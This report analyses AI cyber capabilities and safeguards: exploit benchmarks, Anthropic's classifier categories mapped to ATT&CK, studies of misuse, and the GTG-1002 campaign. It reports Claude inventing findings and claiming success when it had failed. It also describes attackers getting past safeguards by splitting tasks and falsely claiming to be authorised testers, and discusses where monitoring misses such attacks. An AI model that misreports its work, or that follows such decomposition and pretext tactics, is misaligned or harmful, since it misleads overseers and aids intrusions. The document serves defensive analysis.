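Benchmarks can show whether models that repair software well also exploit it well. Three models were tested on both *CyberGym-E2E* and *ExploitGym*. For the repair score, they received a proof of concept and a crash log and had to write a patch. When they had to find the flaw as well as repair it, they received only the software and the tools to build it. For the exploit score, they received an input that triggers a known flaw, and standard defences were turned off.

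| Model | Repaired a known flaw | Found and repaired a flaw | Wrote a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.4 did best on all three tasks, which suggests that the abilities are linked. But the models were almost equal at patching, while GPT-5.4 wrote more than three times as many exploits as either of the others, so a good patching score is weak evidence that a model can write exploits.

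The scores for finding flaws partly reflect price, because each attempt had a $10 limit and Opus 4.6 is expensive to run. Without the limit, it found and repaired flaws in 62.6% of tasks, close to GPT-5.4's result with the limit. But it was much worse than GPT-5.4 at exploiting flaws, and more time didn't help. Given six hours instead of two, it stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 successes.

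Models' abilities to find flaws and to exploit them have also improved at different speeds. *CyberGym* gives a model a written description of a known flaw and asks for a proof of concept. In June 2025, the best systems completed about 20% of its 1,507 tasks. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports CyberGym scores of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, success in the Firefox experiment rose from under 1% of attempts to over 70%. According to *Firefox 147*, a page from the same summary, that test left out the browser's process sandbox, so these exploits would not have been enough against the real browser.

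Either a new skill or steady improvement could produce a jump that large. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its exploits. At 98% per step, it will finish about 67%. Real steps aren't this uniform, and models can often go back and correct mistakes, but the example shows how exploitation could lag behind debugging for years and then catch up quickly. The Firefox result therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic or Beren is right about how Mythos Preview got its skill.

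Stronger models have since beaten the spring results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the bugs in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and 42.4% on *ExploitGym*. Memorisation may explain part of the drop from 100%, though the new bugs may also be harder.

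Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate test on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. That is far from reliable, but in May most models couldn't finish any of the V8 exploits.

Claude Opus 5 is the best evidence that a strong model can still be better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports Anthropic's finding that the model identifies vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos but is much less able to exploit them. A developer might therefore be able to offer much of the defensive benefit with less of the danger. The two abilities are only partly separate, though, because Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym*, and fell behind mainly when the models had six hours instead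 of two.

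## Which stages of an attack do not look like ordinary programming

Besides exploiting a flaw, an intruder has to do many things that ordinary programmers rarely need help with, such as hiding in someone else's network or stealing data. A filter has a better chance of recognising requests for these. Anthropic's July 2026 list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block broadly follows this distinction, though a few entries do not fit it well.

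### The four categories and the reasons for them

| Category | Anthropic's reason | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | It helps attackers far more than defenders, and the possible harm is great | Ransomware, wiping data, sabotaging power or water supplies, avoiding antivirus software, removing stolen data, writing or debugging malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Professionals do it daily, but it imitates an attack, and only authorisation makes it legitimate | Penetration testing, exploit development, password attacks, moving between machines, testing industrial control systems, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
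| Low-risk dual use | It usually serves defence | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | It improves security and offers little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, fixing known flaws, translating code into safer languages, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow, apart from mistakes in the safety margin |

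Anthropic says defenders regularly evade security software or remove data in tests, but it blocks both because real attackers often do the same and the harm can be severe.

The list covers only part of online crime. Phishing that delivers malware is prohibited, but these classifiers do not cover theft from cryptocurrency wallets or scams that involve no malware. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these activities.

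### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. It divides an attack into 15 "tactics", or goals, such as stealing passwords. The table below pairs each tactic with signals that a safeguard might detect. Neither MITRE nor Anthropic publishes this comparison, and Anthropic did not organise its list by tactic, so the matches in the last column are approximate.

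| Tactic | What could give it away | Nearest Fable 5 category |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (learning about a target) | A named organisation, or scans of its network | Low-risk |
| Resource development (obtaining tools and accounts) | Malware, or an open request for an exploit | Prohibited for malware, high-risk for exploits |
| Initial access (getting in) | A live system that belongs to someone else, or a stolen password | High-risk |
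| Execution (running malicious code) | Malicious code starting on someone else's machine | Depends on the code |
| Persistence (keeping the foothold) | A secret account or program on that machine | High-risk |
| Privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions) | Attempts to exceed what the owner allows | High-risk |
| Stealth (hiding) | Attempts to hide from security software | Prohibited |
| Defense impairment (breaking security tools) | Attempts to disable security software or alter logs | Prohibited |
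| Credential access (stealing logins) | Other people's passwords | High-risk |
| Discovery (exploring the network) | A search for accounts and machines after a break-in | Not listed |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | Stolen logins used on one machine after another | High-risk |
| Collection (gathering data) | Large amounts of someone else's private data | Not listed |
| Command and control (directing hacked machines) | A covert channel to those machines | Prohibited |
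| Exfiltration (removing data) | Data leaving its owner's control | Prohibited |
| Impact (disrupting or destroying) | Encrypted or deleted files, or a ransom demand | Prohibited |

Most of these signals do not appear when someone fixes a bug. Discovery and collection are exceptions among the later stages, because administrators list user accounts and search through files every day. Whether that work is suspicious depends on whose network it is and how the user got in.

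Splitting work into ordinary requests matters most during resource development. CISA describes this tactic as creating, buying or stealing things that support later stages, so an attacker can finish it before interacting with a victim's systems. This stage includes exploit development, as well as the crash reports and repairs that look like maintenance.

Red teams, which imitate attackers with the owner's permission, need nearly everything in the table. They break in, collect passwords, move between machines and try to hide, because the client wants to know whether its security staff will notice. They may copy some data out to prove that a thief could. They don't need to extort the client or destroy its data.

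Anthropic's rules for verified users have not always matched these needs. In July, Anthropic said users of its Opus and Sonnet models could not unlock prohibited work through its online application. Its newer Red Team tier covers "adversary emulation", which normally includes evading security software. The uses Anthropic names as forbidden in every tier include extortion and mass destruction but not evasion, so the company may now allow evasion in authorised tests, although it doesn't say so.

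### Signals in a request and signals in an agent's actions

Some of these signals can appear in the text of a request. A user might state a malicious purpose, ask for a ransom note or paste in other people's passwords. A classifier can recognise these without knowing more about the user. But text is often ambiguous. The same script might be used to copy every customer record to another server for a backup or a theft.

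When a model writes code in a chat, its provider sees the request and the code, but not which machine the user later runs it on or what it does there. An agent connected to tools reveals more because the model issues each command and reads the result before choosing the next. The provider can therefore see which system the agent connected to, whether a password worked and what files it found. In the example of the copying script, the record might show that the agent had logged in with a password found ten minutes earlier on another company's machine.

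MITRE's entry on the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes network scans, tests of stolen passwords and the creation of a backdoor account. Each of these is an action against a real organisation, whereas a request for code might not mention any organisation.

An agent's record can help distinguish exploit development from debugging even when there is no victim. If a user asks an agent to investigate a crash, the record shows whether the agent stops after fixing the bug or goes on to gain control of memory, which maintainers rarely need to do.

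A provider still can't tell from an agent's actions alone whether an attack is authorised. A red team's agent would scan a network and move through it much as a criminal's would, so the provider would also need to know whether the network's owner had agreed. The provider has even less evidence before an attack reaches any network, because an agent debugging a program on the user's own computer isn't connecting to a victim's system.

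### Where Anthropic has found misuse

The most detailed public evidence about where in an attack people use AI comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein chose accounts with enough detail to classify, summarised what each had done, and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations.

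They used an older version of ATT&CK, which had a single tactic called "defense evasion". MITRE has since split that tactic into stealth and defense impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026).

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any form of defense evasion | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Obscuring files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
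| Impairing defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of the misuse was preparation. Lateral movement, exfiltration, privilege escalation and impact together made up only 8.7% of the observations. But preparation is not always hard to recognise, because it includes writing malware, and few ordinary programmers ask for help with a program that steals passwords.

The results describe the attackers Anthropic caught, so they may overstate the activities that are easiest to detect. Anthropic would have had little reason to ban someone who asked only for debugging help. ATT&CK puts malware and exploits under the same technique, "develop capabilities". Of the 574 accounts that used this technique, 560 wrote malware, so at most 14 developed exploits under it without also writing malware. With so few of these accounts, the study can probably reveal little about people who asked only for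 debugging help.

Perhaps few attackers wanted Claude only for exploits during that year, when its generally available models were poor at writing them. Or attackers may have used it that way without Anthropic recognising them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that difference may come from how the score is calculated, since moving through a victim's network is likely to raise the impact rating. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27).

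The most dangerous accounts stood out for how they connected stages, which let the model carry out an attack with little human help. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing ways to detect this, including signals for long autonomous sequences and for decisions by the model about where to go next. These signals depend on how actions fit together, so a classifier can't find them in a single request.

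The interface an attacker used was not a useful sign of risk. Four-fifths of the banned accounts misused Claude Code, but so many legitimate programmers use it that its use is weak evidence of misuse. Accounts that used only chat were about as risky as those that used only coding tools.

Attackers may be moving into later stages of an attack. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that searches for valid accounts inside hacked systems rose 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while phishing fell 8.6%. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase.

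### Cases that fit the categories badly

Exploit development has few of the signs of a live intrusion, because a researcher can write an exploit on their own computer, against their own copy of a program. A filter can recognise an explicit request for an exploit, and may recognise attempts to defeat a program's protections, but criminals and security professionals do both. Anthropic therefore reserves exploit development for verified users.

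The boundaries are awkward even for them, because the Defense tier covers confirming a flaw but not exploiting it, and for a bug like Heartbleed, confirming it and exploiting it take almost the same work. Anthropic's July list puts bug bounties, in which companies pay people to report flaws, in the high-risk category with penetration testing, but individual bounty hunters can apply only for the Defense tier.

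Whether finding a vulnerability counts as what Anthropic calls "high-uplift" depends on what other widely available models can do. Once another such model can find a flaw, a request to find it goes from high-risk to low-risk, even though its wording hasn't changed.

This may happen quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic will give software makers 30 days, down from 90, to fix serious flaws before it publishes them. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027. One reason for it is that Anthropic thinks different models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs.

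If Anthropic is right, it would need to test other companies' models regularly and adjust its classifiers to keep the boundary in the right place. Anthropic says only that the classifiers might change in response to feedback and experience.

Judging flaws by severity wouldn't solve this, because a serious flaw can be easy to find. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

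Anthropic treats reverse engineering malware as benign but prohibits debugging it. Both involve giving the model a malicious program and asking how it works, but debugging makes the malware work better. A hospital hit by ransomware needs to know what the program did and how to remove it, but has no reason to improve it.

The distinction is sensible, but it may be hard for a classifier to apply when a request only asks what a section of code does. By October, Anthropic was warning that the classifiers on its general models might interrupt malware analysis, and it offered verified access to people whose work they blocked. This isn't necessarily a change of policy, because the July list was written for Fable 5 and the October warning also covers newer models. But someone who follows the July list could still have their work blocked.

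### Late signals and early skill

Safeguards have the most information once an attack reaches a victim, but by then there may be little time to act. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, attackers went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. In another, attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Reviewing stored logs the next day would have been too late in both cases, so a safeguard would have had to block the actions as they happened.

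Obvious activity can also go on for some time. One attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic found no cyber operations of this kind on Fable or Mythos and credits their safeguards for this, but Fable had been generally available for only about two months of the period.

Some of the scarcest skills are needed much earlier in an attack. *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* (Kumari) reports an Anthropic study in which an internal model combined several flaws to break out of Chrome's sandbox. In its demonstration, loading a web page opened the Calculator app on a Mac. Google assigned 62 vulnerability identifiers to Anthropic's Chrome findings, including 13 for sandbox escapes. A criminal could do the same research without a victim or a stolen password. Once the exploit worked, they might need no more help from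 the model, in which case its provider would never see the later stages.

Early work does sometimes come to light. According to CyberScoop, the operations that Anthropic disrupted included an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates.

Anthropic also thinks commentators pay too much attention to exploits. It sees a greater risk in AI making every stage of an attack faster and cheaper, and some of its cases support this. A Russian espionage group got in mainly through phishing that abused legitimate login systems. A criminal linked to the ShinyHunters group searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often attackers manage without a new exploit.

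Attackers like these still need to use stolen logins and remove data. If they use a model for those stages, their requests contain signs of an attack that safeguards can detect. Someone who wants a new exploit for well-protected software needs the model's help before there is a victim, when the only evidence available to a filter may be code and questions about it.

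## The 2025 espionage campaign that gave Claude Code small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. This is the best-known case of real attackers splitting up their work, and it took place on live networks, where a safeguard should have had many signs of an attack to detect. The group gave Claude small technical tasks without revealing their real purpose and also claimed to be doing defensive security testing. Because the group used both tactics, the case is weaker evidence about splitting than it might seem.

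### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Its full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), describes how the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat puts the number at four.

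A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen logins on other machines and sorted the data it found. People decided whether to move from exploration to attack, whether to use stolen logins to go further into a network, and what data to take. In a summary of its report, Anthropic estimates four to six such decisions per hacking campaign, which seems to mean per target.

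Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude searched a database for 2 to 6 hours and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on it. People accounted for roughly 3 to 5% of the time in these examples, well below the 10 to 20% of effort Anthropic attributes to them overall. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted effort.

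The estimate also seems to leave out the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

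Anthropic's summary describes a large attack "executed without substantial human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), uses the phrase "partially autonomous", which fits Klein's account better. Anthropic first wrote in the summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

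### Small tasks and a false claim

Anthropic has given slightly different accounts of how the group got Claude to cooperate. The full report describes tasks that looked legitimate individually, and that Claude carried out without the wider malicious context. But to explain how the operators persuaded Claude to take part at all, the report says "The key was role-play": they posed as employees of legitimate security firms. The summary mentions the small tasks first and the false claim to work for such firms second.

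Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, gave a third version under oath in December 2025. He testified that the attackers "in some instances" falsely claimed to be doing ethical testing (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said that once they had convinced the models, they spread the work over many accounts, and separate copies of Claude did parts of the attacks on different targets.

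"In some instances" might mean that small tasks were enough by themselves the rest of the time, that the attackers had other tricks, or that some tasks would never have prompted a refusal. To find out, someone would have to give Claude the same small tasks without the false claim, then the whole attack with it, and compare the refusals. Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison, so the campaign doesn't prove that splitting alone is enough.

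The false claim probably mattered a good deal, because trying a stolen login on another company's server is legitimate only if the company has agreed to a test. GTG-1002 was splitting up a penetration test. An attacker who splits exploit development into ordinary programming tasks might not have to lie at all, so filtering those requests is a different problem.

The campaign also provides little evidence about difficult exploits. Anthropic found that the group relied mostly on open-source security tools and hardly at all on advanced exploit development. The exploit Anthropic describes targeted a well-known type of web flaw, which is much easier than breaking out of a modern browser's sandbox.

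Some of the tasks may have looked suspicious even on their own. In the database example, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a backdoor account and ranked the results by their intelligence value. A penetration tester might do some of this, but would have little reason to rank a client's secrets by their value to a spy. It is unclear from the report whether all of this happened in one conversation. If it did, a filter reading that conversation missed good evidence of an attack, but if the group spread the steps over several conversations, each would have contained less evidence.

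At least one copy of Claude may also have had a broad view of an operation. Anthropic describes Claude as dividing attacks into tasks for other copies, although elsewhere it says the group's own software kept track of progress. A copy that divided up an attack must have received more than a fragment of it, so splitting could not have hidden the plan from that copy. The group would have had to rely on the pretence of an authorised test to make the attack seem legitimate.

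### What gave the campaign away

The full report attributes the detection to how sustained the attack was. Graham testified that Anthropic noticed the attack within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. He said the company runs several systems that look for suspicious behaviour, including cyber classifiers and rules that match known suspicious patterns. He said one of these systems triggered an immediate human investigation, but did not specify which.

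Klein told VentureBeat that each query looked legitimate in isolation: "Only in aggregate did the attack pattern emerge." Graham said much the same about the work spread over many accounts. Both statements support watching patterns of activity, because whatever screening Anthropic had in 2025 let the individual tasks through.

Screening requests one at a time may still have raised the first alarm, because a long attack gives even a weak classifier many chances to flag something. A classifier that flagged only one in a thousand of the group's requests would produce about five flags over 5,000 requests. A busy legitimate tester would collect some flags too, so an investigator would have to look at the rest of the account's activity to tell the attacker from the tester.

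Anthropic detected the group too late to prevent all the harm. Claude could search a victim's database in an afternoon, while Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice the group. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams for longer operations. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder who already has a way into the victim's network. If Claude had refused the right request, that might have helped the victim more than a later ban, even if Anthropic never learned what the request was part of.

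Over the ten days after the detection, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early and developing ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts.

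Anthropic therefore strengthened both kinds of safeguard. Guru and colleagues report that by June 2026 its most capable models had real-time safeguards that blocked individual requests for prohibited activity, such as extracting data in bulk. Such safeguards might have stopped some of GTG-1002's later tasks without information about the others, despite the group's claim to be testing defences.

Guru and colleagues also show that it matters which patterns a monitor looks for. They gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but the group had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts had used more. A monitor that counted suspicious techniques would not have distinguished the group from those accounts. The score of 100 is less informative than these counts, since Anthropic devised the scale after it knew what the group had done.

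### The model's mistakes

Claude often overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained logins, but they didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

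Anthropic gives no error rate. It describes careful checking, but ten minutes isn't long to verify four hours of work by a model that makes things up. The reviews may have been superficial, or longer than the examples suggest. Some results also need little expert judgement to check, such as whether a login works. An invented explanation of how code behaves would be much harder to catch, so such errors might hamper people who split up exploit development more than they hampered GTG-1002.

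Most of the attempted intrusions failed. Anthropic doesn't say how many failed because of Claude's mistakes and how many because the targets had good defences, so it is hard to judge how much better the group would have done with a more reliable model.

### What outsiders could check

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as server addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own networks. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing detections covered them. An offensive security specialist who goes by djnn complained that little of the report was verifiable, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The Stack also notes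 that Anthropic didn't name any of the tools, and contrasts this with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity on another group suspected of using AI, which did include such evidence.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That may have helped those organisations protect themselves, but everyone else had no indicators to check. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that the news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

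Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that the public still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, which ones ordinary tools could have done, or how often people had to step in. These are good questions about the 80 to 90% estimate, because Claude was often running programs that attackers could already automate.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun was not a neutral observer, since Meta had released such models itself. But Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies it favoured. Graham cited it to Congress as a reason for the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. However, Anthropic also admitted in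 the report that spies had got past its safeguards, which a company would have little reason to invent.

The attribution to the Chinese state is difficult to assess. The full report gives no reasons for it. Klein and Graham later mentioned infrastructure linked to earlier Chinese operations, targets that matched China's interests, and operators who kept office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for Chinese holidays. Anyone working in China might keep those hours, so the infrastructure is probably the better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a Chinese state group would use an American model when it could have built a private one. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen. That is only a guess, and convenience could also explain the choice, since Claude was a very good coding model.

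Later descriptions are a little more cautious. MITRE's entry attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor, and Anthropic itself wrote of a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in September 2026. MITRE's entry doesn't independently confirm what happened. It cites the same reference for every technique, and its details closely follow Anthropic's report. The congressional hearing also relied on Anthropic's account. Graham's testimony is somewhat stronger evidence because he gave it under oath, but he was describing his own employer's investigation. None of these accounts names a victim.

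The same September report, Anthropic's review of misuse since December 2025, offers some indirect support. The company says GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone can now download software that reproduces much of them. This time it published indicators of compromise. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts largely applauded, although Anthropic still gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Microsoft had described the Russian group's theft through hotel Wi-Fi two months earlier, which supports part of that case.

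These later cases make a campaign like GTG-1002's more plausible, but they don't verify the 80 to 90% estimate. They also can't show whether Claude would have done the same small tasks for someone who hadn't claimed to be a tester.

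## How much skill it takes to split the work and reassemble it

Before GTG-1002 could give Claude small tasks, people had to build software to assign them, and not every attacker could do that. The case against request screening depends on an attacker being able to split the work and reassemble the answers. If only experts can do this, a filter might still keep everyone else from getting the model's help.

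### What the attacker has to supply

An attacker has to know what the whole job requires before they can ask for the right things. They also have to recognise wrong answers and make separately written pieces work together.

Faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it, so noticing that something is wrong may be easy. Finding the cause is harder, because the fault may lie in any of the model's answers or in how they fit together. An attacker who shows the model the rest of the work to get help finding the fault also exposes that work to the filter.

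The attacker can't do all the planning at the start either. Exploit development involves many wrong guesses, and each result may change what they need to ask next.

AI models have had similar trouble joining pieces. Irregular reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Producing the pieces and joining them therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

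### The expertise paradox

People who can split the work and reassemble it well may need the model least. Amazon's researchers took several manual steps to turn Fable 5's output into test scripts, and they could presumably have written such scripts themselves. Screening might therefore stop novices, who have the most to gain from the model, while experts split the work and finish it faster.

But planning a job and doing it are different skills. Many software managers plan programs that they couldn't write alone. Similarly, a security researcher who specialises in websites may understand what a browser exploit has to achieve without being able to build one. Splitting the work could let that person build it. The paradox is weaker if many attackers are in this position, but nobody seems to have measured how many are.

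The model's help would enable the website specialist to do something they otherwise couldn't, and would accelerate the work of an expert in browser exploits. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes AI help that lets less sophisticated people take up hacking from help that makes state-backed groups more capable.

Speeding up experts can do more damage than enabling novices. Suppose 100 experts each write four exploits a year. If a model doubles their speed, they write 400 more a year. If the same model lets one novice in 100 write a single exploit, 40,000 novices would have to use it to produce as many.

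Working faster can also make attacks possible for experts, and a filter that stopped every novice would not prevent that. If most of an exploit's targets will have installed the patch within three weeks, an expert who needs a month to write the exploit will have few left to attack, but one who needs a week will still have many. The National Academies, in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it shortens key stages of their work.

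### What controlled studies found

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to study attackers below expert level because little evidence existed about how AI changes what they can do. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three simulated attacks. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest could not.

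Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences could also be due to chance.

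Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it helped them throughout. This kind of help may not be enough for someone who splits the work into separate requests, because much of the reassembly comes late.

Refusals also slowed participants down, which is what developers want a filter to do to attackers. Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. But the trial was not designed to test whether people could get around refusals by dividing the work.

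Che, Poveda and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. They divided eight simple attack tasks into small steps, had experts check that the steps were feasible, and recorded 101 attempts by 38 novices. Novices with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16–1.71). A second analysis, comparing results task by task, also favored AI-generated code, but the difference was not statistically significant.

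Weaker participants gained the most in that study, closing on average 47% of the gap with the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once often do better the next time without any help.

In Che and colleagues' study, the researchers had already divided the tasks for the novices. The result is therefore evidence that beginners can use fragments chosen by someone competent, but it gives little reason to think they could choose the fragments themselves, especially for something as hard as a browser exploit.

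An AI agent might help with the choosing. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one student with no hacking experience as she used an agent on competition puzzles. They found that it gave her an overview, structure and guidance, roughly what a novice lacks when planning an attack. But she was one of the study's two authors and had worked with computer systems for about six years, so a complete beginner might do much worse.

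Data from a large hacking competition suggests that experts gain more from AI agents. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports results for 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. The teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks across all skill levels and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The data comes from the organiser, Hack The Box, and teams don't appear to have been randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways.

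The competition fits the paradox better than RAND's trial, in which novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. Task difficulty could explain the difference. RAND's novices pulled ahead only on the easiest attack, where basic help may have been enough, whereas a hard task gives a skilled person more chances to use a model's partial answers.

### A criminal who could not fix what failed

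In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group used at least two commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The attacker got in through weak passwords on exposed login pages, and AWS saw no sign that they exploited a vulnerability in the firewalls.

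AI wrote the attacker's tools and detailed plans for what to do inside each network. The commands in these plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled when a network differed from what the plan assumed. They couldn't compile custom exploits or work out why an attempt had failed. In their notes, they recorded repeated failures against all but the simplest targets, and they usually moved on to an easier victim.

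This attacker had plans and plenty of working code but couldn't exploit well-protected systems, because they lacked the skill to find and correct mistakes. An attacker needs that skill even more when the model has never been given the whole job.

AWS doesn't describe any attempt to split requests. In one case the attacker gave an AI service a map of a current victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. A filter could recognise that request as suspicious without seeing any others. Screening requests one at a time can therefore still catch at least some low-skilled criminals.

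### Agents that plan whole attacks

Newer agents can do more of the work that this attacker couldn't do. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from RAND's trial to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person only had to step in when a program got stuck. The human participants in RAND's trial had up to eight hours and access to chatbots from 2025.

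Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do work that even fairly technical people couldn't do in 2025. They asked for the attacks in straightforward prompts, so the experiment only shows what a novice can do when safeguards let the model take on the whole job. If a filter blocks the request, the novice has to divide the work, and the better the agent, the more help they lose.

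A harder test of planning is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI also used to compare open-weight models. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

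AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 had found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. Six in ten may still not count as reliable, but an attacker who can retry doesn't need a high success rate.

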